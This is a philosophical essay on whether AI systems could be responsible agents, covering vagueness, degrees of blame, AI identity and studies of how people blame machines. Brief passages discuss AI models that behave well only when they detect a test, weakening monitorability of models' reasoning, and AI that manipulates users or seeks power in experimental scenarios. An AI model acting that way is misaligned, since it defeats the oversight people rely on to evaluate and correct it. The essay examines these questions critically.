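Monitoring models outside tests is also becoming harder. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), find that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

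A model that behaves well only when it detects a test may have more of the control that responsibility requires than one that misbehaves regardless. Drivers slow down for speed cameras, and we still hold them responsible for speeding elsewhere. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, slowing down for cameras even counts against them, since it shows that they can control their speed. The insurer would still be unwise to give such a model a budget, and the model would fail Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's test of commitment.

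### What a developer asks for

Anthropic's published constitution sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. In a passage that Cheema quotes, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". People make this kind of request of an agent they hope will act of its own accord, not of a tool like a ledger.

But the request describes an aim that, according to the audit figures, Anthropic hasn't yet fully achieved. Similarly, telling Srinivasan and colleagues' coders that they were personally responsible did not make them reliably protect the patients. An insurer could add "You own your decisions" to the claims system at any stage, including the first, where no part of the program could read it.

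*Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, examines how much judgement the company leaves to its AI system, Claude. The texts allow Claude to disagree openly and to refuse harmful requests, but they class some other forms of disagreement as misalignment. Anthropic has already exercised its own judgement in choosing the principles, labels and thresholds. Limiting Claude's judgement in this way is a reasonable precaution with a system that might be wrong in dangerous ways, but it makes it harder to test whether Claude could come to reject its makers' values for reasons it recognises. Observers would need to see what Claude does when it disagrees with its makers, and training may have removed some of those disagreements.

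## If systems change in small steps, is any line arbitrary?

If an AI system ever came to reject its makers' values for reasons it recognised, it would probably do so gradually, over many updates. Each update might be too small to turn a tool into a responsible agent. An objector could conclude that there is no boundary, and that wherever people draw a line, they could just as well have drawn it one update earlier.

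Suppose the insurer takes the claims system from stage 1 to stage 5 in one hundred updates. Version 0 applies the fixed rules. One update adjusts the fraud score, another teaches the software to read handwriting, and another lets it keep its notes for an extra day. Nobody has shown that software at stage 5 would be responsible for what it does, but suppose for the sake of argument that version 100 would be. It treats a family's hardship as a reason to pay, keeps its promises under pressure, and can come to reject the targets it started with. The objection then runs:

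- Version 0 is not a responsible agent.
- If version 0 is not a responsible agent, neither is version 1.
- If version 1 is not a responsible agent, neither is version 2.
- The same goes for every later update, including the one that turns version 99 into version 100.
- Therefore version 100 is not a responsible agent.

This is a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains aren't a heap either.

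The same reasoning works backwards. If version 100 is a responsible agent and undoing one update never changes that, then version 0 is a responsible agent too, and the family could blame a rule about burst pipes. Children also change in small steps. A person lives about 6,575 days before her eighteenth birthday, and no single day seems to make her responsible for what she does. If the argument worked, either no adults would be responsible for their actions or all newborns would be.

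Anyone who accepts this argument and gives up the word "responsible" as incoherent would have to give up "tall", "old" and "bald" for the same reason. Most philosophers who work on vagueness think the argument contains a mistake, but they disagree about where it is.

### Finding the false step

Epistemicists think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On their view, one of the premises is false. Perhaps version 62 is not a responsible agent and version 63 is. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that the boundary depends on how people use the word, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. Inspecting the software wouldn't reveal it either. A person who said that version 63 was responsible would be right only by luck, since she can't reliably tell it apart from version 62.

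Even defenders of this view admit it is hard to believe, and it makes the boundary look unprincipled. If update 63 only let the software read one more kind of invoice, it is difficult to see why that should matter for blame. An exact boundary would be easier to accept if something important began all at once, as experience might if it doesn't come in degrees.

Supervaluationists think "responsible agent" is vague because people have never settled exactly what it covers, and could settle it in many acceptable ways. Suppose the acceptable places for the line run from update 40 to update 70. Wherever the line goes, version 20 is not responsible and version 90 is. Whether version 55 is responsible depends on where the line goes, so the claim that it is responsible is neither true nor false. For each update from 40 to 70, the premise that it makes no difference is also neither true nor false,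 because it fails if the line falls at that update and holds if the line falls at another. But the general claim that no update makes a difference is false, because every acceptable line falls at some update.

It sounds odd to say that some update makes the difference although no particular update does, but ordinary language has similar cases. The insurer may owe the family a visit from a surveyor without owing them a visit from any particular surveyor. A more persistent difficulty is that the range of acceptable places for the line also seems to have blurred ends. It is hard to explain why the line could go at update 40 but not at update 39. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. The problem is limited here, because an investigator who can't say where the range begins can still see that version 3 is well outside it.

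### Truth by degrees

Another reply treats truth itself as a matter of degree, from 0 for wholly false to 1 for wholly true. Let the truth of "version *n* is not a responsible agent" be

1 − *n*/100.

The sentence is wholly true of version 0, half true of version 50 and wholly false of version 100. A rule from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz then gives the truth of each premise about an update. If B is less true than A, the truth of "if A, then B" is

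1 − (truth of A − truth of B).

The claim that version 49 is not a responsible agent is 0.51 true, and the same claim about version 50 is 0.50 true. The premise "if version 49 is not a responsible agent, then neither is version 50" is therefore 1 − (0.51 − 0.50) = 0.99 true. The corresponding premise for each of the other 99 updates is also 0.99 true. So the argument has one completely true premise and a hundred almost completely true ones, but its conclusion is completely false.

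The claim becomes slightly less true at each step. The claim about version 1 is 0.99 true, and so is the premise that leads from it to version 2, but the claim about version 2 is only 0.98 true. By version 100, the claim's degree of truth has fallen to 0. Some philosophers say the argument is valid but its premises aren't wholly true. Kenton Machina instead calls it invalid, because he thinks the conclusion of a valid argument should be at least as true as its least true premise.

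If the degree of truth falls from 1 to 0 without rising, the losses at each step add up to 1 even if they are unequal, so the premises can't all be wholly true.

The numbers are hard to justify. Nothing about version 55 seems to make it 0.45 true, rather than 0.46 true, that it is not a responsible agent. But the calculation shows how differences too small to care about can add up to one that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington on the dieter who doesn't care about the difference one chocolate will make but will care about the difference a hundred make.

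Diana Raffman suggests that the premises seem convincing, even if at least some of them are less than true, because people confuse them with the claim that we should give two neighbouring versions the same verdict when we look at them side by side. It doesn't follow that we should give them the same verdict when we look at each one alone. An auditor who works through the versions in order will change her verdict somewhere, perhaps at version 58. If she then looks back at version 57, it will seem responsible too, so she never notices herself judging two neighbours differently.

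None of these replies requires finding the line before comparing version 0 with version 100. Version 100 can weigh a family's hardship against a spending target, while version 0 can only check a date. That difference would remain even if the insurer had moved between them in ten thousand updates. A line at update 55 is arbitrary because update 56 would have done as well, but a line at update 3 would be arbitrary in a different way, because it would separate versions that have nearly everything in common.

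### More and less to blame

The objection is stronger when a lot depends on the line. It seems unfair for version 54 to deserve no blame and version 55 to deserve as much as an adult would, when the two versions are almost the same. Blame could instead increase gradually as the systems change.

Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe two friends who promise to collect you from the airport and don't turn up. Marcia has depression and was struggling to get off the couch, while Thomas wanted to watch a favourite film. Both are responsible for breaking their promises, but Thomas seems more so. Marcia is still clearly a responsible agent, and the question is how much blame she deserves, not whether it is only partly true that she is responsible.

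Coates and Swenson build on Fischer and Ravizza's account, on which a responsible agent must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern and be able to act on at least one sufficient reason to do otherwise. Marcia meets both requirements. She knew that she ought to keep her promises to you and to her other friends, and she would have left her flat if it had caught fire or if someone had offered her a million dollars to go out. Thomas meets them too, but much smaller changes, such as a duller film, would also have led him to act differently. Coates and Swenson propose that an agent is more responsible the closer the actual situation is to one in which she would have acted on a good reason.

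Closeness depends on how much the differences matter, not on how many there are. An extra blade of grass on a lawn usually changes nothing important, while a brief suspension of the law of gravity is a very large change. Coates and Swenson also leave out anything that played no part in causing the action. Otherwise, Frankfurt's Jones would be less guilty just because Black was standing by to interfere.

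This measure suits software in one respect, because the insurer can rerun the same decision with different facts, which nobody can do with Marcia. Suppose version 80 refuses to pay for the flooded kitchen but would have paid if one photograph had been clearer. Version 65 also refuses, and would have paid only if the family had found a lawyer and a journalist. If both versions meet the minimum conditions, version 80 is more responsible for its refusal than version 65 is. The insurer would still have to judge which changes are small in the relevant sense, and couldn't do that by counting the altered words in the file.

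People can also differ in how well they recognise reasons. Coates and Swenson imagine that Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a convenience store. Both would have stopped if they had noticed a security camera, so they are about equally ready to act on that reason. But Alexandra probably grasps fewer of the moral reasons against robbery, and less consistently, so she is less to blame.

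This seems to assign bigots too little blame, since they often fail to see that they have reasons to treat everyone equally. Coates and Swenson raise this objection and answer that a person's present grasp of reasons only partly determines how responsible she is. The same difficulty would arise for an insurer's claims system that had learned to ignore hardship. This failure might reduce the system's share of the blame, but the insurer's managers would have more to explain.

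Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, agrees that blame comes in degrees but argues that even a very fine measure of responsiveness to reasons cannot capture them all. Blame can also depend on how difficult the right action was and how much the agent would have had to sacrifice. Suppose two clerks sign the same wrongful refusal, and both would have refused to sign if a colleague had objected. One would have lost her job by speaking up, and the other would have been late for lunch. The first clerk seems less to blame, even though the same small change would have stopped them both from signing. It is unclear what the claims system could sacrifice. Missing a spending target is a sacrifice only if the target matters to the system, and Semler and Véliz disagree about whether anything can matter to a system without feelings.

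If blame starts very small and grows with ability, a mistake about where it starts will also be small. Two people who put the minimum at version 50 and version 53 would disagree only about whether a few versions deserve a trace of blame or none. But Coates and Swenson keep a minimum that an agent must meet to be responsible at all, and they don't say that blame begins near zero there. Some decisions also can't be gradual. The insurer either asks the system to justify a refusal or it doesn't, and a manager can't treat software as a fraction of a colleague.

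### Equal above a threshold

Political philosophers meet the same problem when they explain why people are equals. People differ in how well they reason and how fair they are, yet hardly anyone thinks the cleverest should have more basic rights. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, bases equality on the capacities to have a conception of one's own good and a sense of justice. Anyone who has both capacities to a minimum degree is owed equal justice. Rawls treats a greater capacity as a natural asset like any other, which may suit someone to be a judge but doesn't entitle her to more liberty.

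Rawls calls this kind of feature a range property, and explains it with a circle of radius 1. Points 0.2 and 0.9 from the centre are both inside the circle, and neither is more inside it than the other. A point 1.1 from the centre is outside. Being inside is all or nothing, even though distance from the centre varies continuously.

Being a responsible agent could be a range property too. Versions 80 and 95 would then both be fit to answer for what they do, although version 95 understands moral reasons better. They might still deserve different amounts of blame for the same refusal, since a threshold can determine whether it makes sense to blame an agent at all, while how much blame it deserves depends on how well it understands moral reasons.

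Rawls counts infants as moral persons because they have the potential to develop the two capacities in the normal course of things. That part of his account doesn't carry over here, because potential may be a good reason to protect someone but isn't a reason to blame them. Nobody resents a baby for what she will be able to understand in ten years, and the family has no reason to resent version 0 because it will one day become version 100.

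An opponent can object that a range property only moves the arbitrariness to the threshold. In *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality*, Floris (2023) raises this objection against Rawls, asking why differences in ability matter below the threshold but not above it. Rawls answers that such differences are a matter of luck, like other natural talents, but Floris replies that reaching the threshold is also a matter of luck.

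Reaching the threshold is arguably less a matter of luck, because most people would have reached it in most circumstances. Floris thinks this shows only that reaching it should count for more, not that nothing else should count. How much luck is involved also varies from person to person. If two infants, one with a severe cognitive disability, both reach the threshold, the disabled child was luckier to get there, but this can't make them unequal.

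Thomas Christiano has suggested that crossing the threshold changes what kind of being someone is, whereas further improvement doesn't. Floris doubts that changes above the threshold are always superficial, because someone with great moral and intellectual powers might be hard to recognise as the same person if she had only just enough to qualify. Christiano (2014) describes two options. Either people's status is equal in one respect and unequal in another, or differences above a threshold are like differences in talent and don't affect status.

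In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) argues that societies construct equal status and should base it on the range property rather than directly on the varying abilities beneath it. People can have moral reasons to look only at the range property without denying that these abilities vary. Floris looks for such a reason in a moral attitude that we owe to everyone with moral status.

The practice of blame may explain why responsibility has a threshold even when abilities increase in small steps. A contract works similarly. A man who can't understand its terms isn't fairly bound by it, while someone who understands them well enough is bound just as much as a lawyer who understands them better. Further understanding makes no difference once a person can really agree, because the agreement is what binds him. To blame someone is to demand something of them, so an agent must have enough ability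 to understand the demand and meet it. Ability beyond that may make a failure less excusable, but the agent doesn't need it to be open to blame at all.

This gives the threshold a purpose but not an exact location, since "well enough" is vague. Rawls admits that the minimum for moral personality is likely to be especially vague, and thinks people should settle doubtful cases within particular practical problems. He also warns against confusing that vagueness with the idea that basic rights should vary with ability. An insurer may reasonably require less understanding from the claims system before asking it for an explanation than a court would require before finding it guilty.

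### Ten, fourteen or eighteen

Legislators have to set an exact age at which a court may convict a child. Offaly Independent's *‘Reckless’ to consider raising age of criminal responsibility* (2026) reported in June that members of Northern Ireland's Assembly would debate raising the age from 10 to 14. The leader of the DUP, a unionist party, called it reckless to consider the change. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, has called for the minimum age to rise to 14, according to Family Law's *Bar Council calls for minimum age of criminal responsibility to rise*.

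A gap of four years shows how much room there is for disagreement, but not that any age would do, since a minimum of 3 or 40 would be absurd. Whatever the minimum, a child who steals a bicycle the day before reaching it will be exempt from prosecution, while an equally mature child who steals one the day after reaching it will not.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Roper v. Simmons* sets out the reasons for accepting that result. In 2005 the court held that states may not execute anyone for a crime committed before the age of 18. The 5–4 decision overturned statutes in 25 states, according to the O'Connor Institute. The majority reasoned that juveniles are generally less mature and more reckless than adults, more open to pressure from others, and less settled in character. Even a terrible crime is therefore weaker evidence that a juvenile is beyond reform.

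The majority acknowledged that these are differences of degree. It accepted that the qualities of youth don't disappear at 18, and that some people under 18 are already more mature than some adults will ever be. It still concluded that "a line must be drawn," and chose 18 because society already uses that age for many purposes. For instance, nearly every state kept people under 18 from voting, serving on juries or marrying without their parents' consent.

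Lawyers had argued for letting juries judge each offender's maturity instead. The court thought the risk of error was too high, because a brutal crime could lead jurors to discount evidence of immaturity. The prosecutor in Christopher Simmons's own case had argued that his youth counted against him. The court added that even experts find it hard to tell passing immaturity from permanent corruption. Psychiatrists' rules forbid them to diagnose antisocial personality disorder in anyone under 18, and the court saw no reason to expect jurors to judge better.

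A fixed line can make fewer mistakes than case-by-case judgement, even though we know in advance that it will make some. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 seventeen-year-old murderers are as mature as an adult, and that juries misjudge maturity in 20% of cases. A line at 18 treats all 100 as immature and gets 5 wrong. Juries get 20 wrong, including 19 immature offenders they treat as adults. If juries erred in only 2% of cases, they would make fewer mistakes than the line.

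The two kinds of mistake also differ in seriousness, because an offender who was more mature than the law assumed could still get life imprisonment without parole, whereas nobody can correct an execution. The court's reasoning therefore supports a cautious line for execution, but doesn't imply that people under 18 are not responsible for their crimes. A legal system can consistently convict a boy of 15 and refuse to execute him, because the two decisions have different consequences and need different lines.

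A fixed age limit must also specify when age is measured. The court recounts that a British Act of 1933 used the offender's age at sentencing, while an Act of 1948 used his age at the time of the offence. Under the earlier rule, a young man could be executed because his trial was slow. The later rule is better suited to judging blame, which depends on what he was like when he acted.

### Abilities that don't grow together

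Age is a useful substitute for maturity because most children's abilities improve together and everyone ages at the same rate. A version number has neither advantage, since the insurer can give the next release any number it likes, and version 71 may be better than version 70 at reading plumbers' reports but worse at keeping promises. Teams of AI agents likewise fell further behind single agents on some tasks than on others.

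A sorites series needs a scale that determines whether a word applies, such as the number of grains for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that words that depend on several scales cause trouble for theories on which truth comes in degrees. Two reddish patches may differ in hue, brightness and depth of colour, and there may be no answer to which is redder. Likewise, two claims-handling systems may differ in ways that leave neither closer to being a responsible agent.

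An average would hide this. Suppose researchers score two systems out of 100 on three abilities:

| | Recognising moral reasons | Acting on them | Keeping commitments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's system | 95 | 90 | 10 | 65 |
| A rival's system | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The insurer's system has the higher average, but it can hardly keep a promise. If responsibility requires at least 50 on each ability, only the rival's system qualifies. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, similarly argues that an agent needs five elements: perception, intent, a way of weighing what matters, constraint and feedback. Each comes in degrees, but a system that wholly lacks any one is not an agent, however capable it is otherwise. The theory is about agency, not blame, and Ferreira reports no experiments, but a list of minimums seems a better model for responsibility than a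 single score.

The objector can still put the hundred updates in the order they happened and argue from each to the next. But the series will be less orderly than a growing heap. "Not a responsible agent" might become less true for thirty updates and then more true again, so the system could cross the boundary several times. Some updates might also be large. Suppose commitment requires remembering a promise, and a system with every other necessary ability gets an update that first lets it remember anything between conversations. That update could make the system a responsible agent. The premise that the update makes no difference would then be plainly false, and everyone could identify the update responsible.

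Unevenness rules out a boundary based on a single number, whether a version number or a level on a scale of autonomy. It doesn't rule out a list of conditions, but it makes such a list harder to apply. The insurer would have to repeat every test after each update, whereas a court only has to read a birth certificate to check someone's age.

### Authority granted overnight

Some changes to software are sharp because people decide to make them. On Monday the claims system needs a signature for every payment, and on Tuesday it can spend £2,000 without one. In Ferreira's theory, a system either acts under someone's mandate (an authorisation that the person can revoke) or it doesn't. If it does, the person or organisation it acts for is answerable for what it does, and if it doesn't, its owner is responsible for it. The owner and the party the system acts for can be different, as when a supplier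 runs the software and the insurer decides what it may do. The insurer could then withdraw the system's authority while the supplier kept it running.

These rules draw exact lines, but they concern which people answer for the software. Neither the £2,000 limit nor the removal of the clerk's signature can make the system a responsible agent if it wasn't one before.

Authority can still change what a responsible agent is responsible for. A clerk who can only recommend payment isn't to blame for a refusal that her manager insisted on. Once she can approve claims herself, she may be to blame for a refusal. If the claims system were already a responsible agent, Tuesday's change could make it answerable for decisions it didn't control before.

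The gap between authority and ability is also useful. The insurer can keep the system's limit at zero and raise it to £2,000 only after the system passes the insurer's tests, whereas nobody can delay a teenager's development until the law is ready. The tests only have to show that giving the system this authority is safe enough while people still answer for the results, not that the system is a responsible agent.

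### Which version answers?

Suppose version 60 refused the family's claim in March, and the insurer hears their complaint in September, when it is running version 75. The court could ask what the young offender was like at the time of the offence because he was still there to answer for it. However much he had changed, he had a single body and a continuous life, but software often has neither.

*How to Count AIs* illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A man accepts his AI assistant's offer to speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in systems from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the helpers no longer exist, and no company recognises the one that approved the change. It isn't clear whether the eighteen copies of the assistant that took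 part were eighteen agents, one agent, or parts of a larger group.

*How to Count AIs* distinguishes "thin" identification, which connects each action to a person or organisation that can answer for it, from "thick" identification, which picks out the AI agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals. Thin identification would be enough for the family to get their money, since the insurer owes it whichever version of the software refused. Blaming the software itself would require thick identification.

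Shared goals don't always determine which systems count as the same agent. Suppose twenty copies of version 60 handle claims in parallel, and one of them refuses the family's claim. If agents are units with shared goals, all twenty may count as one agent. Yet the other nineteen never saw the file. They would have made the same decision, but people don't deserve blame for what they would have done in somebody else's place. The insurer has good reason to retrain all twenty, but retraining them to fix the fault doesn't imply that they all deserve blame. If the insurer later merges the memories of the copy that refused with those of a copy that had objected to such refusals, there is as much reason to identify the merged system with one copy as with the other.

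Updates raise the sorites argument again in another form. Version 61 seems to be the same agent as version 60, version 62 the same as version 61, and so on, until a version shares neither memories nor goals with the one that refused the claim. People change gradually too, but at every stage of a person's life only one individual could be her.

Whether version 75 can answer for the refusal may depend on what it has inherited. If it has the record of the decision and still applies the same standards, it can explain the refusal, admit the mistake and change those standards. If an update has replaced both, it can only describe what an earlier system did. The insurer could restore version 60 from a backup and question that, but then the family would be talking to another copy.

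*How to Count AIs* suggests creating stable units by law. Each would be a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI systems, and the law would recognise its actions only if they carried a secure digital certificate. The system in charge could give other systems limited permissions under the same certificate. Investigators could then tell which unit had acted, and that unit could pay damages from its own property. But the systems inside it could change completely between the act and the payment, so the certificate could show which unit owes damages without showing that anything still running deserves blame.

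Later copies and updates can't change whether version 60 was responsible when it refused the claim in March. That depends on whether it had the necessary abilities then, so this objection doesn't move the boundary between tools and responsible agents. Copying and merging do make it harder to hold a system to account afterwards. No choice of threshold can solve that problem, because a system could be clearly responsible when it acted and yet no longer exist to be blamed. The argument from small steps shows that no exact update number marks the boundary, just as no exact hour marks when a child grows up, but it doesn't show that version 0 and version 100 are on the same side.

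## Do people's habits of blame decide who is responsible?

Most philosophers who ask whether a machine could be responsible look for a property of the machine, such as an ability to respond to moral reasons. Defenders of the relational view think a thing's moral standing depends more on how people relate to it than on its inner properties. If they are right, the boundary between tools and responsible agents shifts when people's habits change. The claims system could become a responsible agent without any change to its software if everyone came to resent it the way they would resent a careless clerk.

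### Going by appearances

*Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (Coeckelbergh, 2009) starts from the fact that nobody can look into another person's mind. When a court decides whether a man acted freely, its members can only reconstruct the crime and imagine themselves in his place. Coeckelbergh argues that if we hold people responsible because of how they appear to us, we can do the same with robots. A robot that appeared to choose freely and to understand morality would have "virtual responsibility", whatever was going on inside it. The blame would also be virtual, so the robot would only need to look unhappy when people scolded it. Coeckelbergh thought that no robot of the time gave the impression of being a moral agent, and that people should blame users and designers until one did.

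David Gunkel's book *The Machine Question* (2012) reaches a similar position by criticising the alternatives. Gunkel argues that any list of features that defines a moral agent will leave something out, and that consciousness, which often appears on such lists, has no settled definition. Gunkel proposes giving moral weight to the whole relationship instead of to a definition of either party.

Coeckelbergh's argument shows that we have to judge by appearances, but it doesn't show that appearances settle who is responsible. A doctor may have only symptoms to go by and still get the disease wrong. Appearances are also easy to produce. The insurer could give its stage 1 rules a trembling voice and a letter begging for forgiveness, which would give the family a target for their anger without changing the rules.

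Coeckelbergh can reply that some ways of judging appearances are better than others, and that a few questions about the kitchen would show that the trembling voice is misleading. That is true, but they would do so by showing that the rules can't understand or answer a complaint. Appearances would then matter as evidence of abilities, and the boundary between tools and responsible agents would depend on those abilities.

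### Two drivers, one crash

The relational view also makes it important to know what people's habits are. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked 786 Americans about a car with two drivers. The main driver steers, and the back-up driver steps in to correct mistakes. Either can be a person or a machine. In one story the main driver fails to swerve, the back-up driver does nothing, and a pedestrian dies. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. These are the averages, with the two ratings combined:

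| Main driver and back-up driver | Main driver's rating | Back-up driver's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 74 | 74 |
| Person and machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine and person | 57 | 73 |
| Machine and machine | 68 | 69 |

A machine that shared its mistake with a person scored 11 to 15 points lower for blame than one that made the same mistake alongside another machine. In a second story, only the back-up driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian. It scored between 81 and 87 whether it was a person or a machine, so participants weren't lenient towards machines in general. They also thought the two kinds of driver were about equally competent. The lower scores for machines appeared again in a study of 779 people, but not in a study of 973 people in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

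### Robots, companies and judges

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 participants a story about Jarvis, who used a fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions people fell ill, and in others nobody did because heavy rain diluted the chemicals.

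Participants' blame depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on what kind of agent Jarvis was. Knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, and the kind of agent for about 4%. Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee. When people fell ill, they blamed the robot less than either, and somewhat less than they blamed a robot whose action happened to harm no one. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm, people look for a human who is "really" responsible. The difference between the two robot cases was only borderline statistically significant, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies much on that result.

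People may also mean different things by "responsible". Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, separated eight meanings in two experiments with about 200 people each. Participants read about bail decisions that a human judge or an AI program had made or advised on. They attributed more authority, skill and obligation to the humans, and were more willing to say that the task was the human's. These differences were at least 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. But humans and AI got similar ratings for causing the outcome, deserving blame and owing compensation. Blame and compensation had the lowest ratings, so participants may have been reluctant to blame anyone.

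The results of such studies vary with the story. *Blaming Humans and Machines*, a 2023 paper that sums up the research, finds that people usually blame AI systems more than they would a vending machine, but less than they would a human.

### An AI that robs a bank

Newer studies describe AI agents more like those now in use. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told people in Britain and the United States about an AI system and a user who between them hack into bank accounts. Between about 50 and 85 people read each version. They rated blame from 0 to 100:

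| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking and the AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI orders the hacking and the user does it | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money and the user decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

Participants usually put more of the blame on the party that chose the crime, but they still blamed humans more than AIs. They gave a blame rating of 94 to a person who decided to hack and 74 to an AI that made the same decision. This supports Stuart and Kneer's finding that people blame a robot less than a human for the same harmful act.

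In another version, the AI also chose its own goal, because it had begun to seek power. Participants rated its blame at 73, almost the same as when the user had set the goal. Hakli and Mäkelä think the source of a machine's goals matters a great deal, but it seemed to make little difference to these participants.

The tendency to blame machines less than the people they share a task with also appears outside driving. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in all. Participants imagined that a two-member team had made a harmful mistake with bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants, but were not told which member was at fault. They gave a human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, if the teammate was an AI than if it was another person. The gap ranged from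 0.24 (small) to 0.71 (fairly large) standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person. It appeared even when participants imagined that they were the human on the team. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance, but the result fits the one for cars.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, even if that person had little power to prevent the failure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous drug and she doesn't catch the mistake, people blame her and not the chatbot.

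Elish's explanation of an air disaster shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification covered, and no certification covered how pilots and automation worked together. The pilots were therefore the only part of the system that could officially have failed. The operator in the Uber crash fits this pattern only partly, because she was in fact negligent.

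People can also blame the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

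One participant had given 10% of the fault for a leaked manuscript to its author, 40% to the company that ran the AI, 35% to the editor who used it and 15% to the AI. Dividing the AI's share among the other three in proportion to their own shares would have raised the author's to about 12%. The participant instead raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%. In 27% of the cases where people had blamed the AI, the victim or the user also ended up with more than a proportional share.

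People who supervise machines may judge responsibility differently. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. The screen showed six possible actions in each of ten emergencies, but the software let some participants use only four, two or one of them. The last emergency always ended in a crash. People with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

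A clerk at stage 3 who could only click "approve" would probably feel the same way, even if the public blamed her for the refusal. A "reject" button might restore her sense of responsibility without giving her time to read the file. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering such "pseudo-choices".

### Can a whole society be wrong about blame?

These habits change for reasons unrelated to what anyone deserves. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI that decides to hack as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had asked for the same thing. Likewise, a lesson about legal persons more than doubled the share of fault people assigned to the leaked manuscript's author, who had done nothing new. If blame made people responsible, the lesson would have made the author more responsible.

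Whom people blame can also depend on what they fail to notice. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examines whom people hold responsible when a chatbot manipulates its users. In a scenario where the chatbot posed as an authority, 22 participants named the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. But when people overlooked the manipulation or thought it normal, they more often blamed the model or even the users, so a company could escape blame by manipulating people more subtly.

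Blame depends on claims about what someone did, knew and could control, so a whole community can be wrong about who is responsible. A town that agrees that a woman's curse killed its cattle is wrong about her, however settled its habit of blame is. If people learn that the nurse had no way of spotting the chatbot's error, they ought to withdraw their blame and perhaps apologise to her. They would have nothing to apologise for if blaming her had made her responsible. Some things do depend on practice in the way the relational view suggests. A banknote, for example, is money because people treat it as money, and they can't all be wrong about that.

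Coeckelbergh mentions that people often blame animals, though on the usual view animals don't deserve it. An owner who scolds a dog for a shoe it chewed an hour earlier is probably blaming it wrongly, even if a million other owners do the same.

Still, philosophers can't ignore people's habits of blame when they develop a theory of responsibility. If a philosopher concluded that only left-handed people deserve blame, we would suspect that the theory was about something else. Strawson had good reason to start from resentment and gratitude. These habits settle what the word "responsible" means, but they don't settle which machines are responsible, just as the way people use the word "poisonous" doesn't settle which mushrooms are poisonous.

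Experiments can help with the first of these tasks. They suggest that people's blame depends on what an agent knew and whether it chose the harmful act, so the knowledge and control conditions aren't found only in philosophers' theories. The evidence on consciousness is less clear. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, people who thought AI systems could feel pleasure and pain were hardly more likely to blame them (the correlation was 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match). But two thirds of participants gave AI the lowest possible score for feeling, and with so little variation a link to blame would be hard to detect. Véliz could also say that people who blame an unfeeling machine are mistaken.

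Or participants may not mean moral blame. Awad and colleagues point out that we can say a forest fire is "to blame" for driving people from their homes without wanting to punish it. We can't tell from a score of 74 out of 100 whether participants resented the AI, thought it had caused the loss, or wanted somebody to repair it. Researchers could find out more by asking participants whether an apology from the AI would make any difference.

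The experiments can't show that a real machine has crossed the boundary, because the machines in the stories have the disputed abilities by stipulation. Participants read that Jarvis "knows" about the pollution and that the AI decides to hack, so their answers can't tell us whether the claims system has these abilities.

Habits of blame could still help a machine become responsible indirectly, as they do with growing children. Stuart and Kneer expect blame to become an important source of feedback for machines that work with people. If the insurer trained its system on families' complaints, the system might learn to treat hardship as a reason to pay, an ability that would count towards its being responsible. But if people really do blame a robot less when its gamble ends in harm, a robot trained on their blame might learn to choose gambles that hurt someone.

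## Where does the law draw the line, and what follows if it is misplaced?

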